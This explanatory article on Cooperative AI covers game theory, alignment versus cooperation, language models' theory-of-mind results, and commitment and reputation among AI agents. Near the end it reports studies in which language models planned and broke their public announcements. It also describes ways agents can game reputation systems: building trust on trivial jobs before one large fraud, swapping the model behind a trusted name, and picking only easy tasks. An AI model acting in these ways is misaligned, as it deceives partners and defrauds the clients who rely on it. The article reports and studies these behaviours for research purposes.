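# Building AI systems that can cooperate, and deciding when the work must be done

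## What is cooperation between AI systems, and how does it differ from alignment?

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies how AI systems, and the people who use them, can reach results that are better for everyone involved. The difficulty predates AI. Two drivers who meet on a single-lane bridge, or two states that would both save money by disarming, can see a better result and still fail to reach it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that named the field, describes cooperation problems as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare "but are not easily able to do so".

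In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a program. Most of the agents discussed here are AI systems that act for somebody else, such as an assistant that books meetings or a car that picks a route. The person or organisation an AI agent acts for is its principal. The term comes from economics, where it covers employers, shareholders and anyone else who delegates a task. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) explains that an agent is useful only if it has enough freedom to apply its own knowledge and judgement, but that this freedom also lets it depart from what its principal wants. Any other agent, human or machine, that an AI agent has to deal with is a co-player.

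A joint gain is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pattern of behaviour in which no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour. An equilibrium need not be good. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, and an arms race can be one too.

An example from Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, shows how the terms relate. Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coast road, worth 2. If both pick the same road, congestion reduces the value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does (6 against 0 if the other takes the coast road, 3 against 2 if it takes the motorway), so both take it and get 3. Splitting up would raise their total from 6 to 8, but the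 car on the coast road would get 2 instead of 3, so on a single trip this would not benefit both. Over many trips, both would gain by taking turns, averaging 4 each, but they have no way of agreeing to do so.

### How often interests overlap

Dafoe and colleagues sort situations by how far the parties' interests agree. At one extreme is pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the others, and at the other is pure conflict, where whatever helps one party hurts the other, as in chess. In mixed-motive situations, which fall between these extremes, interests partly agree and partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict, the only case in which cooperation is impossible, is rare. As evidence, they point out that the overwhelming majority of the 144 simplest possible games, those with two players and two options each, contain some common interest.

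When two players each have two options, there are four possible outcomes. Each player can rank these from best to worst in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) reduces these to 144 games by treating games that differ only in the labelling of the options as the same. For any ranking by one player, exactly one ranking by the other reverses it, so 24 of the 576 pairs, or 6 of the 144 games, are games of pure conflict. Exactly one ranking also matches it, so another 6 are games of pure common interest. The remaining 132 are mixed.

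Mixed games can still be difficult. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) uses a shorter list of 78 games, which also treats the two players as interchangeable. It divides them into 21 games where the players share a favourite outcome and 57 where they do not and have to find a compromise.

This count gives every game equal weight, but nobody knows how often each one occurs in real life. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is rare in real life, and they give two further reasons. Adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a chance to cooperate, even if only against the third. And two players who rank the outcomes in opposite order may still find common ground if one can do the other a favour that helps the recipient more than it hurts the giver. A more serious limit of the count is that players with a common interest may not need help to act on it. In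 some of the 144 games, players who consider only themselves reach the outcome both like best. The count shows that there is usually something to cooperate about, but not whether self-interested agents will miss the opportunity. The standard illustration of how they can is the prisoner's dilemma.

### Two faithful agents and a bad result

Suppose two farms share a well, and each has an AI agent running its pump. Each agent can hold back or pump freely. If both hold back, each farm earns 3. If only one holds back, its farm earns 0 and the one pumping freely earns 5. If both pump freely, the well runs low and each farm earns 1. In the table, farm A's earnings come first.

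| | B's agent holds back | B's agent pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agent pumps freely | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Farm A's agent cannot know what farm B's agent will do, but it earns more by pumping freely in either case. If B's agent holds back, pumping freely earns A 5 instead of 3. If B's agent pumps freely, pumping freely earns A 1 instead of 0. B's agent reasons the same way, so both pump freely and each farm earns 1, when each would have earned 3 if both had held back. This is the game's only equilibrium. Situations like this, in which each party does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates, are called social dilemmas.

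Neither agent has disobeyed or misunderstood its owner, and neither has miscalculated. Farm A would still earn 1 if it replaced its agent with a more faithful or smarter one. The argument assumes that the agents meet only once and that neither side can make a binding commitment. Agents that expect to meet again, or that can sign an enforceable contract, are playing a different game with different equilibria.

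Giving the agents the goal of caring about everybody would move the dilemma from the agents to their owners. If both agents here maximised the farms' combined earnings, both would hold back, since holding back raises the total from 5 to 6 when the other agent holds back and from 2 to 5 when it does not. But each owner has to choose which kind of agent to install. A farm with a public-spirited agent earns 3 if its neighbour has one too and 0 if its neighbour has a selfish one, while a farm with a selfish agent earns 5 or 1 in the same cases. These are the payoffs in the table, so each owner earns more by installing a selfish agent, whatever the neighbour does.

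The prisoner's dilemma is not necessarily typical of most encounters. It is the only one of the 144 simple games in which each player has an option that is better whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than they need to be if they both choose that option. In other games, players can miss joint gains for other reasons, for instance because there are two good equilibria and each player aims at a different one.

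### Alignment and cooperation

Researchers generally use "alignment" to mean the problem of getting an AI system to want what its principal intends. It concerns one agent and one principal, and the principal's wishes take priority. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem and contrast it with the "horizontal" problems central to Cooperative AI, which involve several principals whose preferences all count. Researchers working on cooperation take those preferences as given and look for joint gains. Successful alignment gives an agent and its principal a pure common interest, but it does not remove the conflict between farm A and farm B.

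Sourbut and colleagues express this contrast mathematically, using four quantities that each run from 0 to 1. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match those of its principal. Individual capability is how close an agent comes to the best available response to what the others do. Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another. Collective capability is how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the highest possible average payoff. The two pump agents score 1 on both individual measures but 0 on collective capability, which would be 1 if they found a way to earn 3 each.

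The loss can be nearly total. Sourbut and colleagues measure it as the gap between the best achievable average and the actual one, divided by the gap between everyone getting their favourite result and everyone getting their worst. In the well example, the loss is (3 − 1) / (5 − 0), or 0.4. If the 3 were 4.9 and the 1 were 0.1, the agents would reason exactly as before, but the loss would be 0.96. One lemma in the paper shows that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 1 even with perfectly aligned, perfectly capable agents and a single equilibrium. Similar preferences are not enough to prevent this. Another lemma shows that, as the number of available actions grows, there are games in which the agents' preferences become almost identical while the only equilibrium stays almost as bad as possible.

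These proofs show that bad cases exist but give little indication of how common they are. Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one of the four quantities at a time. The principals did better as any of the four rose, but alignment made more difference than capability, which the paper attributes to the ease of coordinating in small games. So cooperation is a separate problem from alignment, and no amount of progress on the vertical side will solve it. How large a problem it is compared with alignment depends on the situations in which people place their agents.

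### Ability, willingness and rules

An agent may fail to cooperate because it is unable or unwilling to. A cooperative capability is an ability that helps agents find and secure joint gains, such as working out what a co-player wants. A cooperative disposition is the tendency to cooperate when able to. When a phone call drops and both people call back at once, they are willing to cooperate but miscoordinate, which means they fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal. A skilled negotiator who prefers to take advantage of the other side has the capability but lacks the disposition.

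*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between how far agents want to cooperate and how far they have the abilities and conditions to do so. It also shows that the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. If near-identical AI agents coordinate by leaving messages where the others will look, they may have succeeded because similar agents can guess each other's hiding places, or because each regarded the others' interests as close to its own.

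The field's favourite term, cooperative intelligence, falls on both sides of this distinction. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) starts from an older definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then adds a wide range of co-players and restricts the goals to those that represent mutual gains. *Cooperative AI*, an introductory post by a staff member at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research, instead describes an agent achieving its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". The writer at first took this for alignment under another name, and came to see the difference by thinking about social dilemmas. A reader's comment on the post argues that building trust depends on character as well as skill, and that an AI system trained to be the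 best at it probably cannot also be the best liar. If that is right, training for some abilities will shape dispositions whether or not anybody intends it.

Researchers can also choose between trying to make a single agent better at cooperating and acting as a planner who changes the rules for a whole population. At the well, the individual approach might give farm A's agent the means to offer its neighbour a binding deal. A planner would look for an institution, meaning a shared rule, norm or organisation that shapes how agents deal with one another. One example is a fee of 2.5 for pumping freely. If the other agent holds back, the fee lowers the payoff for pumping freely from 5 to 2.5, below the 3 for holding back. If the other agent pumps freely, it lowers that payoff from 1 to −1.5, below the 0 for holding back. Both agents then hold back, and nobody pays the fee. Dafoe and colleagues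 think each approach needs some of the other, since a planner has to know what individuals want, and a really competent individual can see what change of rules would help the group. Their list of the abilities involved therefore includes institutions as well as understanding, communication and commitment, which belong mostly to agents.

### How the field began

Computer scientists studied groups of interacting agents for decades before anyone used the term "Cooperative AI". In the 1970s and 1980s they mostly simulated such groups, and in the 1990s and early 2000s they built systems for trading, auctions, negotiation and disaster response. According to Dafoe and colleagues, Kraus was already arguing in 1997 that researchers should study agents with mixed motives as well as teams with a single goal.

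AI's best-known successes in games came in backgammon, chess, Go and poker. With two players, these games are zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Researchers had a good technical reason to start with them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy that guarantees a player the best worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently when it can list the options. Mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly align and partly conflict, don't offer this shortcut in general. They also raise questions of trust that don't arise in chess.

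Dafoe and colleagues sorted multi-agent papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations to see how far the field leaned towards conflict. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics and 4% for other multi-agent research. The sorting was rough and 15% is still a minority, so the figures support only a claim about emphasis relative to neighbouring fields. Work on conflict can also be useful in mixed-motive settings, where a method developed for poker later improved results.

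Dafoe and colleagues wrote their paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2020. They chose the name "cooperative AI" because it tells people what the research is for, which "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" would not. They also thought it was important to start early, because cooperation depends on inherited conventions. One of the co-authors, Thore Graepel, had contributed to AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. A commentary in *Nature*, also titled *Cooperative AI*, followed in May 2021 and urged scientists to reconceive artificial intelligence as "deeply social".

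The commentary also announced the foundation, which was funded by a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* notes that the nonprofit is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's first major grant, recorded in its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Vincent Conitzer, to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The Swiss funder added $3 million.

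The scope of cooperative AI is still changing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), a job advertisement from that spring, warned that even the foundation's basic understanding of cooperative AI might have to change, because advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected. In June the foundation joined Google DeepMind and others in offering up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives as one reason that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation. The funding call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, says that most groups of AI agents in use today work for a single principal, and that the mixed populations the theory describes are only beginning to appear.

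## What must an AI system understand and communicate in order to cooperate?

Dafoe and colleagues sort cooperative capabilities into four groups: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Traffic shows how they differ. Suppose a driver wants to cross several lanes to reach an exit. A self-driving car in the next lane needs understanding to work out what the driver wants, and communication to tell the driver that it will leave a gap. It may leave one only if the driver can commit to moving on instead of staying in front of it. Traffic institutions range from the convention about which side of the road to drive on to a charge for entering a crowded street.

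Understanding and communication help when agents miss a joint gain because they lack information. They cannot help the two pump agents at the well, because each would earn more by pumping freely even if both knew every payoff and could talk for as long as they liked. But missing information can prevent a good result even when the parties' interests almost entirely align.

### What a wrong belief can cost

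Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with a game between two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row picks D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column prefers problem C whatever Row does, since it earns 1 instead of 0 if Row picks C and 0.5 instead of 0 if Row picks D. Row mainly wants to pick the same problem as Column, and is happy with either one. If Row knows what Column prefers, both pick C and each earns 1. This is the game's only equilibrium, and neither player can do better.

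Now suppose Row does not know what Column prefers, and thinks Column will pick C with probability p. Picking C then earns Row an average of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.1) = 1.1p − 0.1, while picking D earns it 1 − p. So C is better only if p is above 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to pick C or D, it expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so it picks D. Column picks C, as it always would, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5.

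Row calculated correctly, and the two researchers had no conflict. Row's only error was to put the chance at 50% when it was 100%. If Row had learned one fact about Column's preferences, both would have earned 1.

### What an agent has to predict

For Dafoe and colleagues, an agent understands its situation if it adequately takes into account the consequences of its actions, and what others will do and why. The agent does not have to reason explicitly, so habits that evolution or training has adapted to a partner's behaviour also count as understanding.

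At the most basic level, an agent must predict the effects of its own actions. One method is to learn a model of the environment. The agent records what followed each action, fits a function that predicts the next situation from the current one, and tries out plans on that function before acting. A car can use such a model to predict how far it would slide if it braked on a wet road. Other agents make prediction harder, but their actions also reveal things that only they have seen. If three cars ahead brake for no visible reason, there is probably something on the road.

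To predict a partner's behaviour, an agent can count what the partner has done before. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built a small program that did this for the game rock-paper-scissors. It recorded how often each move followed the moves of the previous round, and it correctly predicted 97% of moves by opponents that always played the same move. Counting works less well with unfamiliar partners. Self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with assertive human drivers, who inch forward at junctions. Counting also helps more with maintaining cooperation than with starting it. Two agents that have never cooperated have no record of how it turned out, so they must either discover cooperation by chance or reason their way to it, which requires knowing why a partner behaves as it does.

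A partner's actions depend partly on its preferences. One way to infer these is inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses ordinary training by reward by working out which rewards would explain observed choices. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario that illustrates this. Jason stands next to a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. He believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket. Suppose an observer initially thought Jason was as likely to dislike apples as to like them, and that people who dislike apples would make the walk nine times in ten, while people who like them would make it one time in ten. After seeing the walk, the observer should put the chance that Jason dislikes apples at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

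This inference depends on knowing what Jason believes. If the box really held oranges and the observer overlooked his mistake, it would conclude that he dislikes oranges. Preferences and beliefs jointly explain an action, so an observer usually needs some prior knowledge of one to infer the other. Jason may also act differently if he knows that somebody is watching. He may try to mislead an observer whose interests conflict with his, but he can also choose actions that make his preferences clear to one who shares his interests.

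Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Whether a car should enter a crossing may depend on whether the other driver thinks the car has detected her. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to keep track of such beliefs. A language model reads an account of what happened and notes, for each event, who learned of it and who knows that they did. A short program then answers questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. It searches backwards for the latest event from which, as far as Amy knows, Ben learned where the cake was.

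A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Many scholars require infinitely many of these levels, but Dafoe and colleagues suggest that in practice people may need only two or three and also have shortcuts such as eye contact.

More levels of belief about each other's beliefs can even make cooperation harder. Suppose two agents will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither cooperates because there are no later rounds to influence. If each knows this about the other, neither gains anything by cooperating in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Each step back requires one more level of belief, so agents that have fewer levels than there are rounds may keep cooperating.

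### Getting a message across

Column could have spared both researchers their loss by telling Row which problem it preferred, but it would first have had to notice that Row didn't know. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. Three colleagues, A, B and C, need to meet at 14:00, 15:00 or 16:00, and all know that everyone is free at all three times. Then B loses 14:00 and tells only A, and C loses 15:00 and tells only A. The meeting can now take place only at 16:00, but only A knows this. As far as B knows, the earliest possible time is 15:00, and as far as C knows, it is 14:00. An assistant acting for A can see that B needs to hear about C's change, and C about B's, if it keeps track of what each person knows. If it assumes that everyone knows what it knows, it will send neither message.

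The receiver also has to understand the message, which depends on common ground, the background knowledge that both sides share and take for granted. A self-driving car needs common ground with a police officer to recognise that a wave means "go through", and with other manufacturers' cars to drive with them in close convoy. Common ground takes effort to build but makes every later message easier to convey, so the amount worth building depends on how much the parties will have to tell each other. Scuba divers manage with a few signs, each with one exact meaning, while American Sign Language takes far longer to learn but lets its users discuss anything. AI agents that train together can also develop their own codes. According to Dafoe and colleagues, these codes typically lack a central feature of human language, the ability to combine familiar parts into new meanings, and much work remains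 before people and machines can talk in this way.

Most channels limit how much the parties can send (the bandwidth) and how soon it arrives. When bandwidth is low, the sender has to compress. "Let's carry this box into the lounge" replaces a long series of instructions about hands and feet, but only for a listener who knows how to carry a box and where the lounge is. Delay means that the receiver has to act alone. A message takes between 3 and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so engineers give NASA's Perseverance rover general guidance and leave the detailed driving to the vehicle. On a motorway, a warning about debris may be useless if it arrives a few seconds late. Delay can also be dangerous in diplomacy. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than twelve hours to process, and Moscow and Washington later set up a hotline.

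Sometimes a partner needs a skill, which takes more than a single message to teach. A car that has learned how drivers merge in one city could teach a newcomer, for example by demonstrating merges for it to imitate. A good teacher works out what the student does not yet know and chooses examples accordingly. Training an AI system to teach is hard because feedback comes only after the student has learned. But the benefits could be large. Dafoe and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go better than any human, would be much more useful if people could learn directly from its inner workings.

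### When to believe what others say

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing and binds nobody. Whether it works depends on how far the parties' interests agree.

In the stag hunt, two hunters each earn 1 if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after stag alone loses 1.2, and one who hunts hare earns 0 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, and the hunters cannot tell from the payoffs alone which to expect. One hunter can solve this by announcing "stag". If the other believes it, the listener's best choice is stag, which makes stag the speaker's best choice too. A speaker who planned to hunt hare would have no reason to lie, because they would earn 0 whatever the listener did.

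In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. They earn 1 each if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver earns 0.5 and the other earns 1.5. A driver who announces "I'm going straight" gets 1.5 if the other believes it and swerves. But a driver who is ready to swerve has the same reason to say this, so the listener can't tell from the announcement whether the driver is bluffing. The listener may ignore it or pretend not to have heard, and the two may still crash.

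Self-driving cars would face both situations. A car can usually trust another car's warning about debris, because a crash would be bad for both. It has less reason to trust a message that the other car is in a great hurry and needs to go first, since any car would gain by sending that message if others believed it. In a game of pure conflict, cheap talk is useless, because the receiver would do better to ignore any message the sender wants it to hear.

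One remedy for dishonesty is a costly signal, an action that would be too difficult to fake. A good grade in a hard course is evidence of ability because a weak student could not easily get one. Another remedy is a mechanism that rewards honesty, such as an auction in which bidders do best by stating what the item is worth to them. Such safeguards matter more as agents get better at modelling others' beliefs, because the same skill helps them choose lies that would work.

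### How well language models infer beliefs

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In the best-known test, a story from the 1980s, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it when she returns. To give the right answer, the basket, a child or a machine has to distinguish where Sally believes the marble is from where it actually is.

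Leading language models now pass this test easily. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 had perfect scores on several versions of it, including one about what one character thinks another believes. The same models still failed some altered stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase while he is away. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower had been in plain view on top of the chest, so Adu would see at once that it was gone. Every model scored zero on this type of alteration.

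Reasoning about beliefs about beliefs is hard to test because a question can mention several levels of belief without requiring a model to reason through each one. For example, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four levels, but if all four people watched the cake's last move together, knowing where it went is enough to answer. You et al. found that only 2.5% of the fourth-level questions in Hi-ToM, an established test, needed a separate event for each level. They built a test in which every main question does. On this test, the average accuracy of four leading models fell from 73.5% at the first level to 20.0% at the fourth, and GPT-6 Sol's fell from 92.0% to 32.5%.

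These figures come from models that answered directly. On the questions told as stories, GPT-6 Sol got 42% right at the fourth level when it reasoned step by step, and 76% with the method that records who learned of each event and has a program do the searching. The model can apparently extract much of the necessary information from a story but often combines it incorrectly. People also struggled, getting only 6.7% right at the fourth level in a small trial, though they could not reread the stories. Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people can handle at least seven levels, but shortcuts may have inflated such results. If two or three levels are enough for most cooperation, failure at the fourth is not a serious obstacle.

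A cooperative agent also has to act on what it infers. Yin and colleagues tested this with scheduling problems for five people who knew different things about one another's calendars. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the beliefs correctly in all 455 cases, but found the best plan given those beliefs in only 309. Some of the failures were ordinary planning errors. In a subset of 335 cases, Claude missed the best plan 103 times when given only the story, and still missed it 52 times when the correct beliefs were written out.

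Most of the plans did not depend on perspective. In 466 of 485 cases, a plan based on the true calendars would have been just as good for the person with outdated information. In the other 19, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found the best plan every time, and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each found it 10 times. In a simulated household, Claude had the opposite difficulty, answering only 71% of the belief questions correctly but completing 38 of 40 tasks. A partner does not need to know everything others believe if only one or two of those beliefs affect what to do next.

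*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tested whether models can separate what they know from what both sides know. Two copies of a model, one playing a tailor and the other a surgeon, had to pick the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. If both know the other's job, they should pick "stitches", which fits both jobs. If only the tailor knows, it should pick the surgeon's word, "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric. If neither knows, they should pick the neutral word, "bicycle".

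Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost always right in the first two conditions, but struggled in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models reached the expected word in only about 20–30% of games in the second condition, often because they treated private knowledge as shared. Nearly all of these were fairly small open models, so the comparison is mainly between such models and one leading system. Each model played with a copy of itself, which may have made the game easier than it would be with an unfamiliar partner.

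### Whether the tests show understanding

Researchers have disagreed about what such results show since language models began to do well on theory-of-mind tests. According to *ToMBench* (2024), early successes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 led some to suggest that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously. Others suspected a "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Reviews of the evidence still differ. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, wrote that many studies show GPT-4 inferring mental states much as people do. But according to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), most authors have reached sceptical conclusions.

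Some of the disagreement is about what counts as theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues argue that it makes no practical difference whether a system contains an explicit theory of other minds, as long as it adapts to other agents. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to what they do. People normally act on their predictions of an opponent, but a language model may not. In 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that always made the same move, the older open model LLaMA-2 70B predicted 97% of the moves. Acting on its predictions would have earned it about 95 points out of 100, but it played the three moves about equally often and earned about 3.

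Newer models show a less consistent gap between answering questions about what their partners know and acting on it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models household tasks in which each agent had private information and could send few messages. On the hard tasks, no model succeeded in all three attempts at any task, often because agents withheld facts that their partners needed, but the models averaged 45% on direct questions about what their partners knew. However, the hard tasks came from a generator that started mostly from examples that models had failed. On the standard tasks, the gap was reversed for Gemini Pro, which completed 39% per attempt but succeeded on only 28% of the direct questions.

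The sceptics' other main argument is that success in one setting may not carry over to another. Muchovej and colleagues compared Jason's choice between box and basket with a choice between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. The two problems have the same logical structure, with waiting time in place of walking distance, so a system with a general theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions should treat them alike. GPT-4o's predictions broadly resembled human judgements in both settings, but its predictions in one correlated only moderately with its predictions in the other (0.48, where 1 is a perfect match). Its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (0.18). GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so this is weak evidence about current ones. The comparison is still a stricter test than another false-belief story would be.

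In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside two older open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, to find out how the models succeed at the task. They compared stories about outdated beliefs with stories about outdated photographs and with short Python programs. In Python, a copy of a list keeps its old contents when the original changes, much as Sally's belief stays the same when the marble moves. The researchers took the output of one attention head (a component that passes information between positions in a text) from one prompt, inserted it into another, and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

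One set of attention heads detected whether a belief, photograph or copy differed from the current facts, and a later set retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads detected the difference in all three tasks. In Qwen, a signal taken from the photograph stories changed answers about beliefs at least as strongly as one taken from the belief stories. Memorised Sally-Anne stories could hardly explain this result, since the mechanism also works on code. The mechanism does not seem to be specific to other minds, though Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models have additional machinery for beliefs. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. A scheduling assistant could cooperate without such a region by relying on a general mechanism for noticing outdated information, provided that the mechanism also worked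 in unfamiliar situations.

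## How can AI systems make promises that others can rely on?

The two pump agents at the well cannot solve their problem by talking, because a promise to hold back does not change what either gains by breaking it. Dafoe and colleagues cite an argument from political science that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or cannot make credible promises. Parties that cannot make credible promises need a commitment device, which is anything that makes a promise or threat credible by changing its maker's options or payoffs.

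Without such a device, an announcement from a language model may give others little reason to rely on it. *When Agents Lie* describes an experiment in which three leading models played repeated games, writing a private plan, making a public announcement and then acting. When the models broke their word, they had usually planned to. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill and another about a bar that may be crowded, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick had planned more than 96% of their breaches. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a partner who has seen it keep its word in one setting learns little about whether it will do so in the next.

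A commitment device can penalize breaking a promise, or it can remove the option altogether, as when an invading general burns the boats. Whether a promise works also depends on its content. If A's agent commits to holding back no matter what, B's agent pumps freely and farm A earns 0. If A's agent instead commits to holding back if and only if B's agent does, farm B earns 3 if its agent holds back and 1 if it pumps, so B's agent holds back. Dafoe and colleagues note that conditional promises are much harder to construct, because they require committing to a pattern of behaviour and not just one action. They give the example of US states that have agreed to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states do the same. Conditional commitments can also make threats more credible.

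### Meeting again

Two agents that meet every day can make a conditional promise without any outside help. Each holds back today and intends to pump freely for good if the other ever does. Let d be the chance, after each day, that they meet again. If both keep holding back, each expects 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − d). An agent that pumps freely today earns 5, and from then on at most 1 a day, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good if

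3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The top of the fraction is what an agent gains by cheating once, and the bottom is the difference between the cheating payoff and the punishment payoff. If d is 0.8, an honest agent expects 15 and a cheat 9. If d is 0.3, the honest agent expects about 4.3 and the cheat about 5.4, so cooperation breaks down.

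The agents must not know which day is the last, or the backward reasoning that undoes cooperation in a ten-round game applies here too. Each must also see what the other did and know whom it is dealing with. The chance that the same two agents meet again and recognise each other must be at least 0.5. Suppose A's agent has a 0.8 chance of returning, but B's agent recognises it only 60% of the time and otherwise treats it as a stranger. The chance that today's conduct affects tomorrow's treatment is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is just too low.

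Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two agents that pump freely every day are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by holding back alone. Punishing a single lapse for ever is unforgiving if agents make mistakes. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A partner who lapsed can therefore restore cooperation by holding back again.

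### Relying on a stranger's record

On an open network, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice. Reputation can take the place of repeated meetings if the next partner knows how the agent treated the last one. Dafoe and colleagues describe a good reputation as an asset its holder puts up as collateral. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that, for reputation to sustain cooperation, the chance of knowing a partner's record must exceed the helper's loss divided by the partner's gain. If the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 2, agents need to know the record more than half the time.

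A record of an agent's actions can mislead. If A's agent pumped freely when dealing with a known cheat, a list of its actions alone would make it look like a cheat too. To tell punishment from exploitation, others need to know which agent it was dealing with, and perhaps whom that other agent had dealt with before.

Clients also trust an agent with more money when it has a good reputation, so it has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose record brings it more and larger jobs. At any time, it can keep working honestly, or take some of its clients' money and start again from a worse position. Suppose it could steal $5,000, but would earn $3,000 more in future profit by keeping its reputation than by starting again. Its reputation alone will not keep it honest. Stealing must also cost it more than $2,000, either in expenses to get back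 into business or in a forfeited deposit. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort an honest agent puts in.

### Agents that can change their name

A farmer who cheats still has to live beside the well, but an AI agent's owner can copy it, rename it or erase its memory. If agents trust strangers until they cheat, an agent that takes a new name every night can earn 5 a day by cheating, while honest agents earn 3.

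One remedy is to make newcomers earn trust. Suppose established agents pump freely against a newcomer on its first day and cooperate afterwards only if it held back. A cheat who takes a new name then gains 2 today but gets 0 instead of 3 tomorrow. Cheating is worse than cooperating only if 3d exceeds 2, so the chance of another day, d, must be above two thirds, whereas 0.5 was enough before. Honest newcomers are also worse off, since they too get 0 on their first day. According to Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, earlier work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when anyone can enter freely, no equilibrium does better than putting newcomers at this kind of disadvantage.

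Hu and colleagues argue that language model agents have a deeper problem than names that are easy to replace. A reputation system attaches ratings to a label, such as an account or a wallet address, but the agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and stored memory. An operator can swap the model behind a well-rated name without telling anyone, or discard a name with bad ratings and start again. A rival can imitate a trusted agent, alter the copy and profit from the resemblance. An agent can also complete thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours and use the resulting reputation to commit one large fraud. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a similar trick, in which an agent accepts only easy, low-risk tasks.

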